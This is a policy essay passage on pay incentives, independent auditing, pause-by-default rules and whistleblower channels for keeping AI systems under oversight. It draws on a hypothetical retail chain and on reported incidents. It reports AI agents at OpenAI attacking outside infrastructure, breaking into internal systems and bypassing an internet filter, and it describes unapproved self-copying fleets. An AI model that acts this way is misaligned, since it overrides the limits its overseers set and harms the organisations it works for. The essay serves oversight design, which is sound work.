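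The law did little to force earlier disclosure. California requires developers to report critical incidents, but NPR reported that the OpenAI incidents known by September did not meet the threshold. In Australia, disclosure was entirely up to the companies, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*. UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies* reports that a parliamentary committee recommended requiring developers to track incidents and report them by clear deadlines. In November, the Australian government accepted similar advice from its own review, including immediate reporting and a regulator that can impose penalties, and it plans to legislate these measures in 2027.

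A reporting deadline could shorten the wait after a discovery like the one in August. It would have made less difference on 27 June, when on-call staff had found the unapproved activity but did not think it serious enough to stop the test.

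## Changing pay and targets so that silence does not pay

No public record shows what OpenAI's on-call staff stood to gain by letting the test continue. But the retail chain's operations manager gets a bonus of $72,000 a year from the 60 unapproved copies for as long as nobody reports them. The chain can punish him when it finds out, take the money back, or not pay it in the first place.

### Penalties, recovery and exclusion

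A $20,000 fine can't deter him by itself, because he would still be $52,000 ahead if discovery were certain.

If the chain also takes back the bonus, he keeps it only when nobody finds out. With p as the chance of discovery, silence is then worth

(1 − p) × $72,000 − p × $20,000

This falls to zero when p = 72,000 ÷ 92,000, so recovery deters him only if discovery is at least 78% likely.

The third option is to leave earnings from unapproved copies out of his bonus. He then gains nothing by staying silent and still risks the fine.

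| What silence is worth to him | 10% chance of discovery | 43% | 85% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine only | $70,000 | $63,400 | $55,000 | $52,000 |
| Fine and recovery | $62,800 | $32,440 | −$6,200 | −$20,000 |
| Fine and exclusion | −$2,000 | −$8,600 | −$17,000 | −$20,000 |

The 85% detection probability applies to five witnesses who report most of what they notice. It falls to 43% if a shared bonus keeps them silent half the time. Recovery therefore works only if his colleagues already report freely, which they may not do if they share his bonus.

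Exclusion also gives him a reason to ask for approval, because approved copies would count. If the controller grants eight requests out of ten, he gains an average of $57,600 by asking. He would also have less reason to bribe an auditor, because a report would cost him $20,000 instead of $92,000. If 70% of what he spends on a bribe reaches her, the reward needed to keep her honest falls from $64,400 to $14,000.

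### No credit above the limit

Someone other than the manager, such as the controller, has to count the copies of the AI system, and should do so from the server company's bills. The count has to be nearly perfect. If the chance of discovery is 10%, silence becomes profitable again once the controller misses two copies.

He could also send the best orders to the approved copies. Suppose the 160 copies earn $320,000 a month between them. If he arranges for the approved 100 to earn $2,600 each and the other 60 to earn $1,000 each, his yearly bonus rises by $36,000 without a cent from an unapproved copy. This would show up as a jump in earnings per approved copy just after new copies start. A simple formula prevents it:

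earnings that count = total earnings × approved copies ÷ copies running

That gives $320,000 × 100 ÷ 160 = $200,000, no matter how he divides the work. The chain would need a similar adjustment for computing power.

The same rule should apply to the supervisor's order target and to the figures used to decide whether the head of purchasing is promoted, since neither person receives this bonus.

The closest evidence comes from bankers' bonus caps, which also stop paying for results above a limit. An analysis published by the World Economic Forum (2015) found that caps reduced bankers' incentives to take risks more than deferring or reclaiming bonuses did. But Ruigrok and Lin (2023), in *Regulating Executive Remuneration at Swiss Global Systemically Important Banks*, advised the Swiss government against caps, partly because caps may drive away talented people and discourage useful risks. The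 chain's cap should do less harm because it rises whenever the controller approves more copies. Nobody appears to have tested this kind of cap on teams that run AI systems.

### Holding pay back and reclaiming it

Banks defer bonuses so that problems have time to surface. A bank can cancel an unpaid bonus (malus) or demand the return of one it has paid (clawback). Ruigrok and Lin found that in 2023 the UK made the largest banks hold back at least 60% of top managers' variable pay for seven years.

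If the retail chain also held back 60% of the bonus and could recover only that part, the manager would keep $28,800 even if discovery were certain. That is more than the fine, so the chain would have to hold back at least 72%. The extra time for discovery does help. If the chance of discovery is 34% each year, the chance within four years is 81% (1 − 0.66⁴), just enough for recovery of the full bonus to deter him. At 10% a year, reaching a high enough chance would take 15 years. Both figures assume that each year brings a new chance of discovery, which is untrue if a bonus has silenced the whole team for good.

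An Australian experiment by Sheedy, Zhang and Liao supports combining deferral with heavy checking. According to Radical Compliance's *Study* (2022), students and finance professionals worked for a mock financial firm and could choose performance pay at once or a larger sum later that depended on their conduct. Deferral reduced misconduct, and the more productive people tended to choose it. However, Ruigrok and Lin point out that deferral was not enough by itself and was accompanied by a 90% audit rate. Few companies check that much of what their AI agents do. Ruigrok and Lin also note that the student results were partly contradictory.

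Companies have also been reluctant to take back executives' pay. Christensen, Gabrielsen and Peterson, in *Where are the Clawbacks?*, examined 6,736 corrections of published accounts by US companies between 2004 and 2019, of which 500 involved alleged misconduct. They could match only 15 to a company reclaiming pay on its own initiative. Even after 2009, when the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began enforcing recovery more actively, the rate was only 7% of cases with alleged misconduct. Possible reasons include the cost of going to court and the fear of putting off future executives. Some companies seem to have dismissed the executive instead.

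At that rate, a recovery rule would hardly deter the manager. If the chain discovered the copies 85% of the time and fined him each time, but reclaimed the bonus in only 7% of those cases, staying silent would still be worth about $51,000 to him on average.

A rule that gives the company less discretion seems to work better. The SEC now requires listed companies to have a policy for recovering executive bonuses after a correction, whether or not anyone misbehaved. *Dodd-Frank Clawbacks* (Ervine, 2026) reports that by August 2026, 118 companies had disclosed whether they had to recover pay, and 19 had concluded that they did. They had recovered $9.8 million, with a median of $193,000, and two had waived repayment, one because it could not contact its former executives. The University of Colorado Boulder (2025) describes research suggesting that companies responded to the rule mainly by strengthening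 their accounting. For the chain, the equivalent trigger would be the controller's count of copies, because proving that the manager meant to break the limit would be much harder.

Executives can often negotiate around such rules. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements* (2021) explains that companies can still change the salary or the size of the bonus. The chain should welcome a higher salary and a smaller bonus, because the manager then gains less from each extra copy, but it should be wary of a larger bonus that compensates him for the wait. He might also delete logs or resign shortly after a payment date, so the chain should compare payment dates with its access and personnel records. Executives can also insure against clawbacks, although Gallagher, an insurance broker, describes the available cover as limited and expensive,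 and the SEC's rule forbids companies to pay for it.

### Credit for reports and for safety

The supervisor's target gives her a reason not to report the extra copies. Suppose she has to place 6,000 orders a day. All 160 copies together place 8,000, but the approved 100 place only 5,000, so if she reports the other 60 and they are stopped, she will miss her target the next day. Until the controller sets a new target, the chain could credit her with the 3,000 orders a day that the stopped copies had been placing.

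She could then start copies just to report them. To prevent this, the chain could base the credit on each copy's average output over the previous month, which would be close to zero for one that started yesterday. It should also check for single breaches split into several reports and for copies the reporter started a few days earlier. A quota of reports would be worse than no credit, because staff who found nothing would have to invent something.

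In at least one experiment, paying people for good conduct made their conduct worse. Sheedy, Zhang and Steffan (2022), in *Scorecards, gateways and rankings*, gave 318 finance professionals a task in which the employer could check compliance only imperfectly. They tested a scorecard that combined compliance with other results, and a "gateway" that made compliance a condition of the bonus. Both led to significantly worse compliance than a fixed salary. Participants could still earn more by completing more transactions, and the checks missed some of the violations that helped them do so. This supports Holmstrom and Milgrom's case for a fixed wage when an important duty is hard to measure, though a short experiment can't show how people behave over a career.

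No AI developer appears to have published a rule that ties executives' bonuses or promotions to keeping AI systems within their limits. The nearest example is Microsoft, which announced in 2024 that part of its senior leaders' pay would depend on progress in security, a narrower goal. OpenAI's job advertisement *Executive Compensation Lead* (2026) describes the company's share schemes as aligning staff with the long-term success of "safely building and deploying" advanced AI. But a share is worth the same whether the company succeeded by working safely or took risks and was lucky.

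A safety bonus would also have to be tied to a definite measure. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) recommended that Anthropic replace the qualitative thresholds in its safety policy with quantitative ones. If executives' pay depended on a qualitative threshold, they would have a reason to argue that the company had not crossed it. A count of undisclosed incidents would be no better, since the people who decide what to record could improve their own score. Planted tests are a fairer measure, provided the executives don't know when the tests will happen.

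### Results instead of usage

Some companies have encouraged growth by counting tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process. Amazon set a target for more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week and ranked staff by the tokens they consumed, according to The Decoder's *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards*. Staff responded by giving AI agents unnecessary tasks. Amazon said the figures did not affect performance reviews, but one employee said managers looked at them. The Decoder's *Meta employees compete for token consumption on an internal AI leaderboard* reports that a Meta employee built a similar ranking of more than 85,000 colleagues, and that some left AI agents running for hours to climb it.

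In October 2026, Amazon told its engineers that heavy AI use does not prove they are productive, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon tells engineers to stop ‘tokenmaxxing’ to look productive*. It is too early to know whether the pointless tasks have stopped.

The retail chain could replace a usage target with targets for the share of products in stock and the cost of each delivery. A team would then gain nothing from copies that reread old price lists. However, it would still gain from unapproved copies that do useful work, which is how the manager earned his $72,000, so the chain would also need the exclusion rule. Staff could also overstock shops to raise the share of products in stock, but this would show up as unsold goods.

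On 13 September 2016, Wells Fargo (2016) announced that it would end product sales goals for its retail staff. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Wells Fargo's new bonuses*, the new pay plan gave more weight to customer service, customers' use of their accounts and branch results, and the bank promised to review the plan for unintended effects. The bank had tried capping unused accounts in 2014, but it set the cap very high, as Fortune (2016) reported.

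Customers opened 40% fewer checking accounts at Wells Fargo in December 2016 than a year earlier, while the number of active customers rose by 3%, according to CNNMoney (2017). We would expect this if staff had stopped opening accounts nobody wanted, but the scandal must also have put off genuine customers. Regulators later ended their orders against the bank one by one, the last in March 2026, according to BTW Media. By then the bank had also replaced its leaders and added controls, so the effect of the pay change alone is unknown.

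None of these figures measures whether staff became more willing to report colleagues. The new plan's branch bonus could even have discouraged them, because it gives everyone in the branch the same reason to keep quiet.

A company that changes its targets should be ready for its record to look worse at first. Clark (2024), in *Wells’ Cross-Selling Scandal Impacted Mortgage Business*, describes research showing that complaints about Wells Fargo's mortgages rose after the scandal, although mortgages had played no part in it. Customers may have begun to look harder for problems, and staff may do the same after their targets change.

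### Charging teams for growth

Instead of working out which earnings to exclude, the chain could charge the operations team for each copy above 100 and subtract the charge before calculating the bonus. The manager's monthly gain from an extra copy would be

5% × ($2,000 − charge)

A charge of $1,500 leaves him $25 a month per copy, or $18,000 a year for all 60, while a charge of $2,000 leaves him nothing. But if each copy earns $3,000 in December, he gains again, so the chain has to revise the charge as earnings change.

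Permissions are harder to price, because a login to the payment system costs almost nothing to create but could cause a large loss. The chain could charge the team for each week the login exists and raise the charge every month, so that the team has a reason to give up a login it no longer needs. Paying must never count as approval, or a team with a large budget could pay to exceed the mandate.

Teams could avoid the charge by running copies on another department's account, which would raise that department's server bill, or by letting ten copies share one login, which would leave the login active in several places at once. The charge should therefore be calculated from bills and access records that the team can't edit.

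There seems to be no direct evidence on charges of this kind. The closest is an opinion in ITPro's *The end of tokenmaxxing*, where the head of a software company argues that a fixed token budget pushes people to use AI models more efficiently. Finlayson (2026), in *AI success depends on business outcomes, not usage vanity metrics*, warns that rewarding people for using as little AI as possible distorts their work just as much. If the chain's charge is too high, shops will run short while the team saves money.

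### Shares that don't punish a delay

At an AI developer, shares may matter more than any bonus. OpenAI's stock-based pay averages $1.5 million per employee (Fore, 2026, *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*). If a warning delayed a release and reduced the company's value by 2%, an employee with $1.5 million of shares would lose $30,000.

A company can reduce that loss by letting shares vest, or become the employee's property, on fixed dates instead of at a product launch. It can also promise never to cancel vested shares because someone criticised it or spoke to a regulator. OpenAI's old exit agreements allowed such cancellations. Once an investigator has confirmed a breach, the company could offer to buy the shares of the employee who reported it at the last price before the report. People might then report just before bad news to lock in a good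 price, so the company should check whether reports cluster before financial results or funding rounds.

OpenAI has removed the six-month wait before new employees' shares start to vest, according to People Matters. It did this to attract staff and encourage them to take risks, but the change also means that new employees lose less if they are fired for reporting something. Suppose an employee earns $1.5 million in shares evenly over a year and loses her job after five months for making a report. Under the old rule she would have lost the $625,000 she had earned so far. Now she would keep it, though she would still lose everything due to vest later.

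### When the whole company gains

All these remedies depend on someone in charge wanting to know about the growth. The 60 copies earn the retail chain $1.44 million a year. If its owners would rather keep that money than enforce the mandate, they won't exclude it from anyone's bonus, so an outside authority has to make the growth unprofitable for the company.

The same arithmetic applies to the chain as to the manager. If the chain can keep its gain and has a 10% chance of being caught, a fine would have to exceed $14.4 million to deter it. Penalties can fall far short of the gain, as the fines Meta expected did when it compared them internally with its revenue from scam ads.

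Regulators can also remove the gain directly. From February 2018 to June 2025, the US Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing its total assets. The bank's assets barely moved between the end of 2017 and early 2025, while those of other large US banks grew by between 18.5% and 141.8%, according to *Wells Fargo’s seven-year freeze sees rivals surge ahead*. The cap affected the company as exclusion affects the manager. The Fed could impose it because banks regularly report their assets to regulators. No regulator receives a comparable count of the copies or permissions of a company's internal AI systems.

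Regulators can hold executives personally liable even when their company would willingly pay a fine for them. The OCC, a US bank regulator, collected $43,175,000 in penalties from eight former Wells Fargo executives. Public Citizen (2023), a campaign group, proposes going further by having banks put deferred pay into a collective fund, which executives would forfeit after a misconduct fine. That would make executives watch each other, but it would also give them all a reason to hide any misconduct they found. The problem would be smaller if anyone who reported the misconduct before regulators discovered it were exempt from the forfeiture.

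When California and Delaware allowed OpenAI to restructure, they required its directors to consider only its mission, that advanced AI should benefit everyone, in decisions about safety and security. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, regards this as the most important of the 20 concessions the states obtained. The requirement could justify the board's giving up profit, but only if the directors learn of the problem, and they rely on executives and staff who may own a lot of shares to tell them.

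Heavier liability also makes silence more valuable to a company that has already broken the rules. If the retail chain would pay $14.4 million whether it confessed or was caught, it would never confess. A regulator could instead let a company that reports promptly give up only the $1.44 million. With a 10% chance of discovery, any fine above $14.4 million for staying silent would then make confession cheaper.

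## Separating the checkers and the stop decision from those who gain

Changing the retail chain's bonuses works only if someone counts the fleet's copies honestly. A counter hired by the operations manager has a reason to please him, because he decides whether to hire her again. Factories in Gujarat, India, hired their own pollution auditors on similar terms, and an experiment there is the best evidence of what happens when someone else hires them.

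### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to send the state regulator a yearly audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The rules were strict on paper. A plant that sent no audit could lose its water and electricity, the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid about $480 on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost about $800. For $480, many auditors probably didn't take all the samples.

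In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) studied all 473 plants that needed this kind of audit in two industrial regions. They randomly assigned 233 plants to a new system for two years and left the other 240 under the usual one.

| | Usual system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, by lottery |
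| Who paid | The plant, about $480 | A central fund, $900 |
| Second measurements | None that auditors expected | Unannounced, for 20% of readings |
| Pay for accuracy | None | In the second year, between $700 and $1,050 per audit |

Independent engineering colleges took the second measurements, usually within a couple of weeks of the audit. Near the end of the second year, they also measured a sample of plants under the usual system, so the researchers could check both groups of auditors against independent readings.

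Under the usual system, 29% of readings falsely placed a plant within the legal limit. For fine particles from boilers, auditors reported that 93% of plants complied, but the colleges found 59% of them over the limit. The auditors' figures also clustered just below the limit, where they would attract little attention.

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution at the plants in the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

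Plants in the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, so the share of plants within the limits hardly changed. The regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so those plants had the most to fear from an honest report. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group enlarged the result. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the reduction fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

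The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. The best clue is that reported pollution in the new system rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the usual system when pay for accuracy began. But every plant in the new system got this change at the same time, so something else could have caused the rise.

Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. A plant can bribe a well-paid auditor if nobody rechecks her work. Rechecks do less if plants still choose their auditors, because an auditor known for leniency gets more business. A lottery does little good if the fee is too low to cover the cost of the measurements.

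The retail chain should therefore copy all four measures. It could draw each auditor by lot from an approved list, pay her from the group's central budget, have someone else recount one fleet in five without warning, and pay more for accurate counts. If it changed only who pays the auditor, the operations manager could still pick the one who asked the fewest questions.

Gujarat's regulator also acted on what it learned. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity to about one in ten plants in the sample. An honest count of an AI system's copies would change much less at a company where nobody was willing to stop the extra ones.

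### Rotating the checkers

Gujarat's three-year limit on auditing the same plant didn't prevent false reports, because a lenient auditor could find work at another plant. Rotating auditors should help more if the person being audited can't choose the replacement.

Klaus Abbink tested this with a bribery game at the University of Bonn, described in *Staff Rotation*, a 1999 working paper that he published as a journal article in 2004. One player, playing a firm, could send up to nine units of play money to another, playing an official, who received three times the amount. The official then chose between an honest decision and one that brought the firm 20 extra units, cost the official six and took three from each of the 16 other players. Each accepted bribe had a 0.3% chance of being discovered, and discovery wiped out both players' earnings.

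In an earlier experiment, the same pairs played together for 30 rounds. Abbink instead matched players at random in every round. The average bribe offered was 44% lower than with fixed pairs, and the official made the harmful decision in 14% of rounds, down from 43%.

Later experiments also found that rotation made officials less cooperative with bribers. *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle* (Fisar, Krčál and colleagues, 2020) found that just as many firms offered bribes under rotation, but officials accepted fewer of them. *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany* (Bühren, 2020) found that officials in both countries were less likely to return a favour to a stranger than to a regular partner. No real employer can change partners after every decision, so rotating auditors once a year would probably have a smaller effect.

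Rotation also has drawbacks, which the game leaves out. Abbink mentions training, higher salaries for staff who must know several jobs, and the loss of familiarity with the work. At the retail chain, lost familiarity could cancel out the benefit of rotation. Suppose an experienced auditor notices 80% of breaches but has become friendly with the manager and reports only 60% of those, or 48% of all breaches. A newcomer who notices 50% and reports 95% of them exposes about the same share (0.5 × 0.95 ≈ 48%), so the chain has paid for her training without yet exposing more breaches.

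A month working beside the old auditor might raise the share the new auditor notices to 65%, and the share she exposes to 62%. But the old auditor could also use that month to pass on her tacit agreement with the manager. The chain can avoid this problem where the work is simple. A newcomer can count copies almost as well as a veteran, so the chain can change that auditor often. Reading transcripts takes more experience, so the chain might keep those auditors longer and rely more on surprise rechecks.

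### When to pause

Even an honest warning achieves little if the person who receives it keeps the system running. Suppose a pause costs the retail chain $50,000 in late deliveries, while a missed incident costs $5 million. If p is the chance that the warning is real, and a pause would prevent the incident, the chain should pause when

p × $5,000,000 > $50,000

That is true whenever p is above 1%.

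The responder on call faces different consequences. Store managers complain to her about every pause, and her bosses would blame her for a missed incident. If that blame would be four times as bad for her as the complaints, she pauses only when the chance of an incident, p, is above 25% (4p > 1). If store managers complained only about needless pauses, her threshold would still be 20%.

She might therefore ignore a warning with a 10% chance of being real, accepting an expected loss of $500,000 to save $50,000. Over a year with 20 warnings, each with a 5% chance of being real, pausing every time would cost $1 million, while never pausing would cost an expected $5 million.

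She can make this mistake without profiting from the fleet, but profit makes it worse. If a pause also reduced her bonus, and she minded the loss half as much as the complaints, her threshold would rise to 37.5%.

The chain could try to correct the balance of blame, but to bring her threshold down to 1%, it would have to make a miss 100 times as painful for her as a pause. Few companies could do that, and an employee who feared that punishment would have a strong reason to hide a miss.

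A pause by default is more practical. The fleet stops after a serious warning unless someone signs evidence, within a fixed time, that the warning is false. The responder no longer has to justify a pause, and store managers can complain about the rule instead of about her.

Checking warnings before pausing can save a lot of money. Suppose 100 warnings arrive, of which five are real. Pausing for all 100 would cost $5 million. If staff can clear 80 of the false ones in half an hour, they need only 20 pauses, which cost $1 million. But if they also clear one real warning by mistake, the total rises to $5.95 million, more than the cost of pausing every time. The operations manager therefore shouldn't be able to clear warnings about his own fleet or change the filter that decides which warnings count as serious.

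The calculation assumes that the fleet does no serious damage during the half hour. If the fleet could empty a bank account in five minutes, the chain should stop it first and investigate afterwards. The chain can also make pauses cheaper by stopping only part of the system. If withdrawing one login costs $5,000 and would prevent the same incident, it is worth doing even with only a 0.1% chance that the warning is real.

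### OpenAI's new response rules

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI adopted a version of this default. When monitoring software flags an activity, OpenAI expects its safety, security and research teams to pause it unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Notifying the teams may take 30 minutes as well, so the activity could continue for about an hour after it is flagged. On 19 July, responders had taken about five and a half hours to begin stopping the evaluation.

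On 27 June, the on-call staff knew that the alert was genuine but decided that it didn't justify stopping the run. If the new rule had applied, it would have called for a pause, because its only test is whether an alert is false. But the rule may not have covered this alert. OpenAI describes it as part of its monitoring of models' reasoning and actions, and the June alert came from a separate cybersecurity tool.

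The rule also does not cover disagreement among the three teams, and the research team may want its experiment to finish. OpenAI has promised to clarify decision rights, including who may approve a restart. The power to approve a restart needs as much care as the power to stop, since the company resumed its cyber evaluations the day after repairing the package store in July. It also planned to list the behaviours that staff must escalate, such as unauthorised coordination between AI agents.

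Two of OpenAI's other projects could make the rule work better. One is a tool for stopping evaluations by task or type of AI agent, so that some pauses would interrupt less work. The other is a set of tripwires and automated probes that regularly test whether the controls work. If the probes also alert the people on call, OpenAI could measure how often they pause in time.

Little public evidence shows whether the rules have worked. On 20 September, an AI agent in a training run got past a filter on internet access and queried an outside chatbot, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. OpenAI stopped the run, then paused other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. This response was much stronger than the one in June, but an AI agent had again reached the internet, less than a month after the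 company described its tighter network controls. By September, OpenAI was also under public scrutiny and had more to lose from another attack, so the new rules may not be the reason it stopped.

OpenAI had also paused some of its training for two weeks in August. Fortune (2026) reported that an internal policy committed the company to pause development if a model presented a "Critical" cybersecurity risk, and that OpenAI had decided its unreleased Astra model presented one. Such a policy helps because people agree to it before they know how much a particular delay will cost. But OpenAI itself decides when a model poses a risk that serious and when the safeguards are good enough to continue.

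To judge the 30-minute rule, outsiders would need the times of each breach, alert and pause, and the name or role of whoever made the decision. They would also need many cases, because even if OpenAI paused in time after all of ten genuine alerts, its true rate of on-time pauses could be as low as 69% (the lower end of the 95% interval).

### METR and Redwood at OpenAI

OpenAI also let outsiders examine the July attack. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent six days in OpenAI's offices over three visits in July and August. Wijk and colleagues published the main terms of their access, so readers can compare their position with that of Gujarat's auditors.

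| Question | Gujarat, usual system | Gujarat, new system | METR and Redwood at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the checker? | The plant | The researchers, by lottery | OpenAI, by agreement with METR |
| Who paid? | The plant | A central fund | No fee from OpenAI, but about $400,000 of free computing credits |
| Who received the findings? | The plant and the regulator | The plant and the regulator | The public, after OpenAI's redactions |
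| Who could order a stop? | The regulator | The regulator | OpenAI |

OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions, mostly about what the AI agents did and why. The agreement excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the security damage, and the company's own investigation and planned repairs. The investigators could therefore describe the agents' behaviour in detail but could not assess why staff had let the test continue on 27 June, even though that date fell within the period.

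OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, except a general description of the terms. It also limited the report to 30 direct quotations from the models' reasoning, whereas the investigators' private report to the company had more than 100. The investigators say OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where the report notes it.

METR didn't take a fee, but it needs companies to invite it back. It could lose access by writing an honest report, just as Gujarat's auditors could lose a client. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge worrying that their report might discourage companies from bringing in outsiders after future incidents. They say this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. METR made a similar admission about its risk assessment of four AI companies.

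The investigators still published findings that embarrassed OpenAI, and the company became more open as they worked. It first planned a two-day visit and supplied about 285 transcripts it had selected. When the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and provided another set of 1,196, chosen by a broader search. Ajeya Cotra of METR said in a New York Times article reprinted by The Indian Express that their view of the incident "changed in big ways" over the six days. The public would have received a poorer account if the work had ended after two.

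They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth and found many of them forthcoming. Staff may be more careful next time, because OpenAI later dismissed the employee who had been METR's technical contact.

The investigators also had only six days, and the transcripts were so long that they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, mainly running on GPT-5.6 Sol. That model had taken part in the attack, although it accounted for only about 5% of the activity. Hjalmar Wijk of METR said the main problem with the AI analysis was that it was "very credulous" about the rogue agents' reasoning. In *Humans can't fight AI with AI*, the journalist Reed Albergotti (2026) treats the investigation as a failed test of the idea that people can use AI to defend themselves against AI. That goes too far, since the researchers could hardly have covered so much material in the time they had without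 AI. But a checker who relies on the company's own model has another reason to want more time.

Some of the strongest criticism came from Redwood's own chief executive, Buck Shlegeris. He told the newspaper that the investigation covered a small part of what had happened, and arguably not the most important part. He thought the agents' break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure was probably more important, and much of that break-in fell outside the agreed dates. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee at the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, pointed out that outsiders examine nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also have secrets to protect. OpenAI replied that the collaboration set an important precedent and that it would use what it had learned to support future investigations better.

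An investigation limited to narrow dates can miss relevant activity. The agents' activity on the German wiki began in May, before the period OpenAI had chosen. Nolan (2026) reports that the company confirmed the incident only after Reuters had reported it, and that unnamed employees told Reuters they had known about it for weeks. According to The Decoder, METR now wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the most serious incidents. An independent researcher leading the investigation could follow the evidence back to May without first renegotiating the dates.

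### Embedded evaluators and required audits

An outside evaluator who works inside a company throughout the year could see a dangerous test while there was still time to stop it. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to having such evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*. OpenAI has since signed agreements with METR and three other organisations, but at least one of them may interview only employees OpenAI chooses.

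Embedded evaluators would learn a company's systems far better than visitors who stay for six days. They would also have years to make friends with the staff and think about their next job. Replacing half of them each year would limit those ties while keeping some evaluators who know the systems.

An evaluator with the power to stop a system might pause it too often, which is the opposite of the problem at the retail chain. She wouldn't pay for a pause, but people would blame her for a missed incident. Suppose she stopped the chain's fleet for 100 warnings that each had a 0.2% chance of being real. The pauses would cost $5 million and prevent an expected loss of $1 million.

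One compromise is to let her order a pause of up to a day, after which a board committee has to decide whether to extend it. The committee members' pay should not depend on the system. The company could still end the pause, but only by recording a decision to go against her advice.

In the White House accord of 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. If each company chooses and pays its own auditor, the arrangement will resemble Gujarat's usual system without the legal penalties.

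An audit law, such as the one in Illinois, can require audits that companies might otherwise only promise. But Gujarat's audits were also compulsory, and auditors still falsely reported 29% of the readings as within the limit. A state that wanted better results could pay auditors from a common fund raised by a levy on AI developers, assign auditors to developers by lottery, and have a second team recheck one audit in five. It would also have to give someone outside the company the power to act on the findings.

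The lottery would work less well if only four or five organisations could evaluate the most advanced models. Each would soon evaluate the same companies again, and might hope to work for them on other projects. The state would then need to restrict that other work and rely more on rechecks, perhaps by its own staff.

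## Building reporting channels people will use

An auditor who counts the retail chain's fleet every quarter could miss three months of growth. The engineer and the supervisor see the fleet every day, but their warnings help only if they reach someone who can stop the extra copies and doesn't gain from them. The obvious person to tell is the operations manager, who earns $72,000 a year from those copies.

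Wilson, Gibson and colleagues (2025), in *Whistleblower protections for AI employees*, quote AI company staff who answered an anonymous survey. One expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation" for using official channels. Another knew of no government channel and believed that using one would breach a confidentiality agreement. Wilson and colleagues campaign for stronger legal protection, and the quotations don't show how common such fears are. Still, a company could do something about both.

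### What to report, to whom and how fast

The chain should ask staff to report anything outside the mandate, without judging how serious it is. OpenAI's on-call staff understood what they saw on 27 June and decided it didn't matter enough to stop the test. The engineer shouldn't need proof either. If she isn't sure whether anyone approved the copies, she can ask, and the channel should treat her question as a report.

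Reports should go to the financial controller, who can stop the AI system's copies and gains nothing from them. A named deputy should receive reports when she is away. A shared inbox is a poor substitute. OpenAI's warning to Australia sat unread in one for almost 36 hours.

If a report concerns the operations manager, neither he nor anyone who works for him should be able to open it. The chain can use its incentive list to block everyone else who gains from the fleet. The reporter also needs a second possible recipient, such as the chair of the board's audit committee, in case the controller is involved. California's SB 53 has a similar rule for large AI developers, which must share internal reports with their officers and directors every quarter, but not with an officer or director whom the report accuses.

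A serious warning should trigger the pause-by-default rule at once. The controller could acknowledge any other report within one working day and decide within three whether to stop the copies. European Union law allows companies seven days to acknowledge a report and generally three months to give feedback. A fleet that grows by 4% a week would be two-thirds larger after those three months (1.04¹³ ≈ 1.67).

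The controller, not the reporter's manager, should then explain the outcome to the reporter. An anonymous reporter can log in with a case number to read the explanation and answer questions. The controller may have to keep disciplinary details private, but she can say whether the copies stopped and why. In *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), the law firm Debevoise advises companies to explain the costs and constraints behind a decision, and to avoid delays that could frustrate staff into complaining outside the company. It also advises investigators who know a reporter's identity not to share it.

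### Adding random reports

Anonymity gives an engineer little protection if only three people could have known about the problem. Suppose she reports that copies of the AI system can edit their own logs. As soon as an inspector asks about the logs, her manager can narrow the source to those three people.

In *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (2019), the economists Sylvain Chassang and Gerard Padró i Miquel model a manager who threatens to punish a witness if the employer intervenes. If the employer intervenes only after a report, the manager can infer from any intervention that the witness spoke, so the threat keeps the witness quiet. The employer therefore has to make intervention a less reliable sign of a report, for example by sometimes intervening when nobody has reported anything.

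Suppose the engineer sends a report in five months out of 100. The chain inspects the logs after each report and in a random 20% of the other 95 months, which adds 19 inspections. Only five of the 24 inspections follow a report, so a manager who sees one can infer only about a 21% chance that she reported him. Random inspections also make silence less safe for her, because he may suspect her even when she hasn't reported him.

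In *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing*, an earlier version of the work, Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2014) recommend first getting people to complain and then increasing enforcement, while keeping constant how much each intervention reveals. The chain could start by responding to reports with a simple recount. If it later inspected more often after reports, it would also need to do more random inspections.

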